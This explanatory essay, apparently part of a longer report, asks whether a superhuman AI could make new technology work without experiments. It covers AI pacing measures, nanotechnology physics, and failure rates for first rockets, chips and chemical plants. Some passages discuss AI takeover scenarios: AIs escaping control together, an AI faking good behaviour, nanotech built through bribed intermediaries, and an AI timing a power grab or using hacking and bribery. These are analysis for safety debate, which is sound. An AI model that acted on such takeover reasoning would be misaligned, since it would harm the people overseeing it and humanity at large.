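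AIs could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them an opening at once, or one AI's visible bid for power might prompt others to join in. People would then need to correct failures quickly. If a second AI escapes human control six months after the first, people may have already dealt with the first, but they may not have time if the escapes are days apart.

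Relying on an AI being too weak to take over is also a critical attempt, because a mistake about its abilities could be fatal. But a critical attempt may be safer than it looks. Developers might be unable to rule out that a system is faking good behaviour, even though their training method never produces systems that do this. They would then be taking a risk they couldn't justify, though nothing would go wrong.

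One reader objected that people could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage. As AI becomes more capable, competition might favour those who leave humans out of decisions. Correcting individual faults would not help much, because each system might be doing what its owner wanted.

Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, though he writes in a personal capacity. In a later essay, he says that safe development depends on progress on safety, evaluation of risk, and restraint in developing new capabilities.

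### Slowing down to learn

Restraint gives developers time, which helps only if they can use it. Opponents of a pause have pointed out that before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense even in 2023, because studying alignment in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act in the world and deceive people, so he thinks researchers could learn a lot from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

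Anthropic's own measures are much smaller. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. No particular incident prompted the delay.

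Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Both also examined the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require, starting at 60 to 90 days.

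| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities | not given |
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks' delay to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks' to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days' delay to superintelligence |
| Longer wait after each new model | about 2 months' and 3.5 to 5 months' delay to the same two milestones, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days' delay to superintelligence, for a wait of 60 days |

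Delaying one training run has little effect because other research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are broadly consistent, but they come from the same family of forecasting models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland calls the uncertainty high and thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.

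Even a 60-day wait falls well short of Amodei's own standard of a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

Still, developers could learn something in that time. If 100 people work on alignment for six weeks, they do nearly twelve person-years of research, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days. They can fix known faults and look for new ones in existing models. But they can't study the faults of the next model, because delaying its training also delays the chance to examine it.

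The waiting period is better suited to finding new faults, because it begins once the new model exists. Anthropic can test the model and use it for alignment research before the model helps build its successor. Fourteen days would have been more than enough to find the GPT-4o fault, which OpenAI detected in three. But a fault that appears only during weeks of independent work, or one that the model is hiding, could easily take longer to find. The commitment also sets a fixed number of days, whereas in iterative deployment the next step depends on what the last one revealed, so a developer that found a serious fault on day 13 would need to wait longer.

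Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so this would probably require an agreement between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, too, now wants development to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, and that he thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. This is compatible with Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, in which he argued that researchers could learn a lot before the critical attempt, but also that nothing would force developers to wait until they had.

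## Whether a superhuman designer could do without experiments

Deploying in steps makes sense because designers learn things from trials that they could not work out beforehand. A superhuman designer could presumably work out more than people can, perhaps enough to skip most trials. The usual example in this dispute is self-replicating nanotechnology, meaning machines that are built with control over individual atoms and can copy themselves.

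Yudkowsky used the example in *AGI Ruin* to show how a hostile superintelligence might win. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins from them, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. These assemble into a tiny factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. People might have only days or weeks to notice if every stage worked the first time, but years if the AI had to experiment. Nobody has built machines like these or shown that they would work.

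### Why thinking might be enough

Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary atoms and molecules, so a designer would only have to work out their consequences. Living things also show that tiny self-replicating machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of algae, which run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. But algae evolved through billions of years of trial and error, so they aren't evidence that anyone could design such a machine without trials.

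Protein folding is a better precedent. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He argued only that it could do so for proteins chosen to fold predictably. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. People who had judged the problem by how hard the calculation looked were badly wrong. However, AlphaFold had learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over several decades. It reduced the need for new measurements by making better use of old ones, and nobody has a comparable collection for artificial nanomachines.

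A designer can also choose machines that are easy to predict. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed computers made of sliding rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than the behaviour of electronic ones. In 1998, Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell around a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or sapphire. He calculated that the vessel could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but planned to fill it to only 1,000, enough to deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. The vessel would not burst even if his estimate of its strength were ten times too high. Even so, the supplement accepts that a first idea for a very new and complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere".

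Better thinkers may also need fewer observations. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, gives the example of Einstein's general relativity. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, so there was good reason to believe it before the eclipse of 1919 confirmed that the sun's gravity bends starlight. The history is more favourable than the supplement's account of it, because Einstein's first calculation of the bending, in 1911, gave half the right answer, and he corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. But the bending depends on little besides the sun's mass and how close the light passes, whereas a nanomachine's behaviour depends on thousands of atoms at once.

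### What an exact calculation would cost

Quantum mechanics describes electrons with a wave function, which has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose a designer divides space into a coarse grid with 10 points along each dimension, or 1,000 points. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers. Describing two takes 1,000 × 1,000, because each pair of positions has its own value, and describing N takes 10^(3N).

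A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing the electrons' joint quantum state on a grid with ten points per coordinate takes 10^84 numbers. Many of these are repeats because electrons are interchangeable, but more than 10^54 remain, and the whole Earth has only about 10^50 atoms. A more intelligent designer would need just as many numbers for this calculation, and could avoid them only by finding a different calculation to do instead.

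The most popular alternative, density functional theory, uses the density of electrons at each point rather than their joint arrangements. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers. Most programs also track a separate wave for each electron, which takes 28,000. In principle, the density determines a material's lowest energy exactly. But nobody has a usable exact formula for the part of that energy that comes from the way electrons avoid each other, so physicists have to approximate it.

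Solar cells and transistors depend on a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The simplest approximation often gives a band gap half the true value or less. A more accurate method called GW is still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide, and it is much slower for large systems. The table shows how the computing time grows if the simplest approximation takes one minute for 100 electrons on a small supercomputer.

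| Electrons | Simple approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Someone building a machine atom by atom would worry more about errors in reaction energies, because these determine which of two competing reactions happens. The ratio of their rates is roughly exp(ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the difference between their energy barriers and kT, a measure of thermal energy, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If the intended reaction's barrier is lower by 0.1 electronvolts, it happens about 50 times as often as its rival. But common versions of density functional theory can easily be wrong by 0.2 electronvolts, so when they predict that 0.1-electronvolt advantage, the rival could actually happen about 50 times as often as the intended reaction.

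Different simulations of the same device can also disagree. In the early 2000s, Mann and colleagues simulated a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. The version with germanium in its tip failed to leave the carbon behind in four runs out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time.

### Facts that calculation cannot supply

Even unlimited computing power would leave some things unknown. An AI could exactly solve the equations for pure silicon and still not know the band gap of a particular lump, because that depends on which impurities the lump contains. In the extreme case, an AI has to guess a password that is the name of the user's first cat. Thinking for longer won't help if nothing the AI has seen is related to the name.

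Critics of the nanotechnology scenario think its designer would lack many facts of this kind. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how each chip behaves. Nobody has comparable measurements for the parts of nanomachines. The critics therefore expect that even a superintelligence would have to make the parts, test them together and learn from the failures.

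Some obstacles have little to do with the theory of the design. In 2008, the physicist Philip Moriarty and his group at the University of Nottingham began trying this kind of chemistry on real diamond. After ten months, they had only a few images of the surface, which were too poor to check the simulations of how carbon atoms would bond to it. Whenever the probe's tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, where they could repair the tip on the sample itself, and got much further.

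### Designing around the uncertainty

Others reply that a designer doesn't have to predict everything. It could calculate the behaviour of a few small building blocks very accurately and then treat each as a unit, much as engineers simulate a circuit without following the electrons in every transistor. It could check fast, approximate methods against slower, more accurate ones and against published measurements. It could also reject any design that would fail if its predictions were slightly off.

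The reaction energies show how much this might help. Suppose the designer uses only reactions with a calculated advantage of at least 0.5 electronvolts over their rivals. If the calculation is wrong by 0.2, the real advantage is still at least 0.3, and the intended reaction happens about 100,000 times as often as its rival. The designer can reject most possible routes because it needs only one that works.

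This reply is convincing for individual parts but less so for whole machines. If one atom in 100,000 is misplaced, a gear of 3,500 atoms, about the size of one that Drexler considered, comes out perfect 97% of the time. A machine of a million atoms comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts, so it would have to tolerate or repair mistakes, as living cells do. A self-replicating machine also has to collect materials and keep working in surroundings its designer can't choose, among dust, water and other chemicals.

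Experimenters have now made some of these operations work. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used specially designed molecules as tools to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon, at four degrees above absolute zero. Four transfers in a row made a pattern of eight carbon atoms. The individual steps succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of trials, which implies about a 70% chance of completing the pattern without a mistake.

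The team made the chemistry more predictable by coating the silicon with hydrogen and exposing only the sites where they wanted carbon. On bare silicon, the same kind of transfer had produced widely varying results. Their simulations also agreed well with what they saw. But they still brought the two surfaces together in tiny steps and took an image after each one to see whether the carbon had moved, so every transfer was partly an experiment.

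In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue and colleagues describe adding carbon to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic overview for readers interested in cryonics, their original tool could do either, so they redesigned it. The new version removed silicon in all 163 trials.

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who had worked on the theory since the early 2000s, co-authored the published results of these experiments. They were right that a tool could hold carbon and then release it, which the chemist Richard Smalley had doubted. Demonstrating this took about two decades, a different surface and at least one redesign. A superhuman designer might have avoided much of that delay, but we can't tell how much from these experiments.

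### No experiments, few experiments and fast experiments

People who say that a superintelligence could "skip the experiments" may mean that it could build a working machine without any experiments, that it could learn from ten trials what people would learn from a thousand, or that it could run all thousand trials in a week.

A designer that needs some experiments can still succeed on the first attempt. In the ball-and-cup exercise, for example, people could measure the ball's speed before their one full run. So even if nobody can design nanomachines without experiments, the first complete machine might still work.

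Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that a superintelligence would need few experiments and could run them fast. In their supplement, they suggest running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combining several tests and separating the results by reasoning. An AI could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Early GPS satellites, for example, could run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction. On nanotechnology, they say only that the problem is mostly one of thinking and that testing need not take very long. The critics make a strong case that a designer would need some experiments, but they don't settle how many a superintelligence would need.

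Faster thinking can't shorten the wait for an experiment's result. If a project takes people 1,000 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for results, an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast still needs just over 100 days. If twenty week-long experiments each depend on the result of the last, they take twenty weeks however many laboratories the AI controls. To finish sooner, it would have to find quicker experiments or do fewer of them.

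Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence*, and expects them to diminish when something else is scarce. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and smarter physicists might not do much better without a bigger accelerator. Other limits include how fast cells grow, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

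Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might, for example, learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. He also thinks ideas are often scarcer than data. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that if there were many more talented researchers, major discoveries like this could happen at least ten times as often.

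*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) presents an economic model with diminishing returns, in which output depends on physical inputs, P, and intelligence, I. A simple version of the formula is Y = 2PI/(P + I). If P stays at 1, raising I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to about 1.8, and no amount of intelligence can raise it above 2. The ceiling disappears if intelligence can easily replace physical inputs, but the paper's main scenario assumes that it can't. The two sides of the nanotechnology dispute disagree about a similar assumption.

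The limit on physical experiments may not stay fixed either. In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter argues that nanotechnology would remove that limit, and that human-like robots could run experiments at least ten times as fast as people can. Nanotechnology can't speed up the experiments needed to invent it, but robots could.

### How much good judgement saves

Researchers have measured the value of choosing experiments well, but only within AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked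 under the same conditions, with at least two trying each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few tasks (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months.

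This is good evidence that a better designer can get by with fewer experiments, but much weaker evidence about physical work, because every experiment was a computer program, scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the score on the practice data was a reliable guide to the final one. A 2.3-fold reduction would cut 230 laboratory trials to 100, but it would not make cells grow faster or keep a probe's tip in shape.

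Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two older Claude models on four tasks, so the models had to find their own ways to measure progress, which is closer to how laboratory research works. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from AI models and found no component new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the result may be due to the tasks as much as the models. Designing the first nanomachine would presumably take more invention.

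Their most relevant result comes from asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Models have so far closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. So today's models still have a lot to learn from running an experiment, even when it takes place entirely inside a computer.

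*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) also found limits to this kind of judgement. Six models proposed 415 small experiments in language-processing research and forecast whether each would succeed. Their forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but Kanke could not show that the models' favourite experiments were better choices than the ones they wrote down first.

### Would an AI's bid for power be just as hard?

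Yudkowsky thinks people would almost certainly fail to align a superintelligence on the first attempt, but that a superintelligence could make radically new technology work with very few trials. This can look like a double standard, because if new designs usually fail the first time, the AI's designs should usually fail too.

The two claims are compatible if success depends on how well the designer understands the problem. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could do 10,000 years' worth of human thinking about a design in one year. People build prototypes partly because that is easier than thinking for centuries. But on this view, the main difficulty is understanding the problem, rather than having only one attempt. Anything that improved people's understanding of AI, including help from AI systems they could trust, would therefore improve their chances of success.

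An AI's attempt to seize power would also be a first attempt. The AI could not rehearse all of it, because testing the reactions of governments, billions of people and other AIs would alert them. If it needed a new weapon, its experiments would take time and might leave traces, such as orders to laboratories, new buildings and accidents. Some critics of the nanotechnology scenario therefore suggest watching for suspicious experiments.

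But the AI would have some advantages over its developers. It could wait until its chances were good and use methods that already work, such as hacking and bribery. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that their argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and the takeover story in their book doesn't use it.

The AI might also accept much worse odds if it had little to lose, for example because it expected its developers to replace it anyway. If it would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, an attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%.

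People would also have to defeat every attempt, because a single success would be enough. If 20 AIs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. In practice, early failures would warn people and probably make later attempts harder. The difficulty of first attempts is therefore a reason to expect hasty or overconfident AIs to fail visibly, but it would not protect people from an AI that correctly judges when it is ready.

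### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends making arguments like these more concrete by choosing one well-defined technology, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long the AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. People would then at least be arguing about the same technology and the same AI. They would still need to check the estimates against something that someone had built.

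Researchers could test this with the new tools for placing atoms. They could give several AI systems of increasing ability the same published measurements and no access to a laboratory. Each system would have to commit to a set of new designs and predict how often each would work before anyone built them. The designs would have to include devices with several interacting parts, because success with slight variations on known tools would prove little. The test would also need many designs. If 300 varied designs all worked on the first attempt, researchers could be about 95% confident that the success rate for designs of that kind was at least 99%.

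If first-attempt success kept rising as AI became more capable, while the data stayed the same, thinking would be replacing experiments. If success levelled off well below 100% and rose again only when the systems received new measurements, a lack of data would be the limit. Researchers already test AI-designed antibodies in a similar way, although decades of measurements on natural antibodies are available for that work.

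## How often first-of-a-kind rockets, chips and plants fail

The human record on first attempts gives a rough baseline for judging an AI's. The best figures come from rockets, computer chips and chemical plants. But "failure" means something different in each field, and only some failures come from design errors.

### Rockets

In March 2025, the German rocket Spectrum fell into the sea about half a minute into its first flight. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, by the company Slingshot, shows why this was not very surprising. Its figures come from Seradata, Slingshot's launch database, and cover 40 orbital rockets that first flew in 2010 or later. The last column includes only the 12 that had flown at least five times.

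| Flight | Failures, all rockets | Failure rate | Failures among the 12 rockets with five flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% | 4 |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% | 1 |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% | 2 |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0 |

Slingshot defines failure strictly. It counts Falcon 9's fourth flight as a failure because it left a small secondary satellite in the wrong orbit, even though it delivered its cargo to the International Space Station. It also counts Ariane 6's first flight, which reached orbit but could not restart its upper stage for a final burn. Companies can be much more generous about their own flights. The head of Isar Aerospace, which built Spectrum, called the rocket's short flight "a great success".

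The table also gives a total of 40 rockets but lists only 39, and it omits Long March 5's successful flights after its second. It marks the second flight of Japan's SS-520 as a failure, although that flight put a satellite in orbit. Starship is missing, presumably because SpaceX did not aim for a full orbit on its early test flights. None of this changes the first-flight rate much, but with only 40 rockets, chance alone could have moved it by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

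The failure rates for later flights are harder to interpret because they exclude rockets that never flew again. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) reports that the American company ABL raised over $500 million, lost its first RS-1 rocket in 2023 and switched to missiles the following year. If the RS-1 had flown again and failed, the second-flight failure rate would be higher. Other rockets have no second flight in the table only because they were new. Spectrum, for instance, flew again in September 2026 and reached orbit.

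Following the same 12 rockets avoids part of this problem. They failed on 5 of their first 24 flights (21%) and 2 of their next 36 (6%), so early flights do seem to be riskier. But these rockets were better from the start, with a third failing on their first flight, compared with half of the others. The group also excludes any rocket abandoned after two or three failures, so even these figures make later flights look somewhat safer than they are.

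Rockets that failed on their first flight also failed more often on their second. Of the 18 that failed at first, 13 had flown again by the time the table was compiled, and 5 of those failed again (4 if the SS-520 counts as a success). Among rockets whose first flight worked, only 2 of 13 second flights failed. The numbers are small enough for this difference to be luck, but it's also plausible that some teams were better than others, or that the first failure hid further faults.

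Earlier counts gave similar first-flight failure rates. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) disputes the belief that most new rockets fail. It counts 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first flights of rocket families going back to Sputnik. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) gives 11 failures in 22 first flights since 1990 but 3 in 10 since 2000, and concludes that new rockets were becoming more reliable. The later 45% failure rate doesn't support so large an improvement. There may have been a smaller one, since 11 of the 18 rockets from before 2010 failed (61%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

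Success rates varied widely between builders. All five new Long March rockets in the table, from China's long-established state programme, worked the first time. Most of the private companies' rockets failed on their first flight, including Electron, Alpha, LauncherOne, RS-1 and Zhuque-1. Many of these companies had never attempted an orbital rocket before, so both the design and the team were new.

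About seven wholly new rockets made their first attempt at orbit between January and early December 2026, though the count depends on how different a version must be to qualify as new. Two of them failed, China's Ceres-2 and Tianlong-3. Older designs also failed. Blue Origin's New Glenn did not put its satellite in the intended orbit on its third flight in April, as Pashankar and Ludlow (2026) reported in *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*. Another New Glenn exploded on the launch pad during an engine test in May, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral* (2026). A table of flights would omit that explosion and so understate the failures of older designs.

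The record of no failures in 12 fifth flights has also ended. The Space Review (2026) counts the February launch of Vulcan, an American rocket, as its fourth, which makes its next launch, in November, its fifth. That launch ended in the loss of the rocket and 40 internet satellites. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026) describes this as the first outright failure in the history of Vulcan's maker. The launch was also the first of a version with six boosters, so in one respect it was another first attempt.

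Few of these failures happened on critical attempts in the sense used earlier. They cost a lot of money, and some ended a company's plans, but the rest of the industry carried on. Electron failed on its first flight in 2017 and has now launched more than 70 times.

### Chips

The first manufactured version of a new chip is rarely good enough to go into production without a redesign. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, has surveyed engineers with the Wilson Research Group for many years about how often this happens, a rate known as *first-silicon success*. Harry Foster of Siemens says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the rate used to be about 30%. It fell to 24% in the 2022 survey and 14% in 2024. According to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, it is now 5%.

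These figures are survey answers, and nobody inspected the chips. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips and the rest on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is only about 16 people, and several of them could have been describing the same project.

Siemens also changed how it recruited survey respondents in 2024. The fall from 24% to 14% is therefore hard to interpret, because the two surveys may have reached different kinds of engineer. The fall from 14% to 5% is more trustworthy, since Siemens recruited the same way both times and the fall is too large to be ordinary sampling error. But the 2026 sample includes many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design, so part of that fall could reflect a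 change in the chips respondents described.

Foster doesn't think the data support any single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more of the failures now come from interactions between parts that engineers had checked separately. The finished product can fail when hardware, software and power supply interact under real conditions, even if each block of the chip is correct and the software runs in an emulator. If more failures do arise this way, Lusser's law, which multiplies the reliabilities of the parts, would be too optimistic about chips, because it assumes that parts that work separately also work together.

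Still, a 5% success rate makes first attempts look worse than they are, because a chip counts as a failure if it has one serious fault among hundreds of working blocks, or if it has to change because the customer's requirements did. Companies usually fix such chips with a *respin*, correcting the design and manufacturing it again. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Companies that make chips only for their own use often budget for one.

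A chip company can often save time by manufacturing an imperfect version and seeing what goes wrong. If it had only one chance, it would presumably spend longer checking and attempt something simpler. Its first-silicon success rate reflects how much certainty was worth the effort, and may be well below the highest rate it could have achieved. Rocket engineers' 55% success rate therefore doesn't show that they are eleven times better than chip designers at first attempts.

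### Chemical plants

The most detailed study of first-of-a-kind projects, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), analysed 44 plants from 34 oil, chemical, minerals and plant-design companies. The US government wanted to know whether synthetic fuel plants would cost and produce what their designers promised, so in 1978 the research organisation RAND began collecting companies' confidential records of similar plants.

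The sample isn't random, because the companies chose which plants to offer, although RAND asked them not to pick one just because it had missed its targets. RAND also asked mainly for large plants with some new technology, and left out 14 others because important data were missing. The analysis covers only completed plants, so it leaves out projects that companies abandoned halfway.

Merrow and colleagues compared each plant's output with the output its designers intended. They used the seventh to twelfth months after start-up to exclude ordinary early problems. Companies normally expected at least 85% of the intended output. Of the 43 plants with usable records, 22 fell short of that, and 23% produced half or less of the intended output. Many of the worst plants never recovered, and their owners permanently lowered their expectations. The nine plants that used no new process steps averaged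 94% of intended output, while the rest averaged 66%.

Four variables accounted for about 90% of the variation in output. The most surprising was the source of the plant's *heat and mass balances*, the equations for how much energy and material enter and leave each step. Engineers use them to size every pipe and vessel. They could take the balances from measurements at earlier plants or calculate them from theory, which worked much less well. The table applies the equation to a hypothetical plant that processes a solid such as coal and has three new steps.

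| Variable | Effect on output, in percentage points | Value for this plant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | +85.8 |
| Process steps new to commercial use | −9.69 for each | 3 | −29.1 |
| Share of balances based on earlier plants | +0.33 for each 1% | 30% | +9.9 |
| Difficulty with waste during development (0 to 5) | −4.12 for each point | 3 | −12.4 |
| Processes mainly solids | −17.91 if so | Yes | −17.9 |
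| **Predicted output** | | | **36%** |

A company that borrowed money assuming 85% would be in serious trouble. The real plants that produced less than 40% were typically even more novel, with four or more new steps and very few balances based on measurements. If the company built the same plant again, and the first one had supplied all the missing measurements, the equation would predict about 88%, even with the same waste problems. RAND did not check this prediction against real pairs of plants.

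Larger or more expensive plants did no worse than others. Once the researchers had accounted for new steps, neither the total number of steps nor joining familiar steps in new ways made a difference. This is quite unlike Siemens's account of chips, but a typical plant in the study had only five or six major steps, so it offered far fewer opportunities for unexpected interactions than a chip does.

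A second equation predicts the ratio of a plant's early cost estimate to its actual cost. The researchers first removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which together explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The equation can be applied, for example, to an estimate the company makes for the same plant while its process is still in research and development.

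| Variable | Effect on the ratio | Value for this plant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | +1.122 |
| Share of cost in new technology | −0.00297 for each 1% | 40% | −0.119 |
| Difficulty with impurities (0 to 5) | −0.02125 for each point | 3 | −0.064 |
| Number of linked steps | −0.01137 for each | 6 | −0.068 |
| Completeness of the estimate | +0.00111 for each 1% | 33% | +0.037 |
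| How poorly the project is defined (2 to 8) | −0.06361 for each point | 6 | −0.382 |
| **Predicted ratio** | | | **0.53** |

A plant estimated at $100 million would therefore cost about $190 million. More than half of the predicted shortfall comes from the last variable, which measures how little the company knows about its site and how little engineering it has done. That variable's effect falls to 0.04011 per point once development is complete. If the company finished development and fully defined the project before estimating the cost of the same plant, the ratio would rise to 0.83.

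RAND intended people to use the equations in this way, and the *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) applies them to an example plant. But the equations fit the original plants better than they would fit new ones. The researchers chose the four variables in the performance equation from dozens of candidates, using the same 43 plants on which they then measured its accuracy. Merrow and colleagues warn against treating the coefficients as exact for any other plant. It is safer to rely on the general pattern that new steps and missing measurements made plants work badly.

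### Late, expensive or not working

A plant can cost twice as much as planned and still produce everything it should, so a cost overrun doesn't show that the design was wrong. For judging whether AI could get a design right the first time, RAND's figures on output are therefore much more relevant than its figures on cost.

In *Low-Carbon Projects*, Barshop reviewed 12 recently completed low-carbon projects in areas such as biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture. After adjusting for the pandemic and supply problems, he found that they cost 31% more than planned on average and took almost 50% longer. A comparison group of 436 projects of similar technical complexity had no cost overrun on average and took 25% longer than planned.

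These projects used commercially proven technology, so they weren't really first-of-a-kind despite their reputation, although half used something new to the company. Barshop found that technical problems had not caused the overruns, which he blames on subsidies that came with deadlines. Companies rushed to qualify, approved the projects before defining them properly, and discovered the missing work later. We can therefore learn a lot from the overruns about how to design a subsidy, but very little about whether engineers can design a working plant.

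New types of nuclear plant have had both long delays and design failures. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland was the first reactor of its type, the EPR, to begin construction. It was due to open in 2009 and did not start regular production until 2023, but it works. Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor cooled by liquid sodium, had a design fault. In December 1995, a few months after it first supplied electricity, sodium flowing past the casing of a temperature sensor made the casing vibrate until it broke. The sodium leaked and caught fire. Monju hardly ran again, and Japan decided in 2016 to close it.

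Projects can also run late because engineers spend extra time getting the design right by finding faults before start-up, or because the design doesn't work and keeps changing. The overall figures for lateness don't separate these causes, so adding those figures to a failure rate would make first attempts look worse than they are.

### Whether the same rates would apply to AI

All these projects had human managers as well as human designers. Some managers in the RAND study sent cost estimates back as too high, and the reduced estimates were usually even less accurate. The National Academies' *Readiness to Proceed for First-of-a-Kind Projects*, a review of work at the US Department of Energy, notes that senior managers often start building while the technology is still in development. It concludes that planning and management matter more to such projects than the scientific and engineering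 problems, and that the department has managed some of these projects successfully.

An AI designer working for the same companies would still face these pressures, though it might reduce them. Companies skimp on early engineering partly because it is slow and expensive, and AI could make it much cheaper. But a company that gets its designs in half the time may bring the deadline forward.

Judging by the RAND equation, a better designer could help most with heat and mass balances and with the number of new steps. If an AI could calculate the balances as reliably as engineers measure them, the invented plant's predicted output would rise from 36% to 59%. The AI could also avoid new steps that the plant doesn't need. Merrow and colleagues found that companies often introduced several new steps at once when they could have tried them one at a time. But the equation doesn't fully support this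 reasoning. The researchers suspected that the balances mattered partly because they showed how early in the process the new steps came. If so, better calculations would help less.

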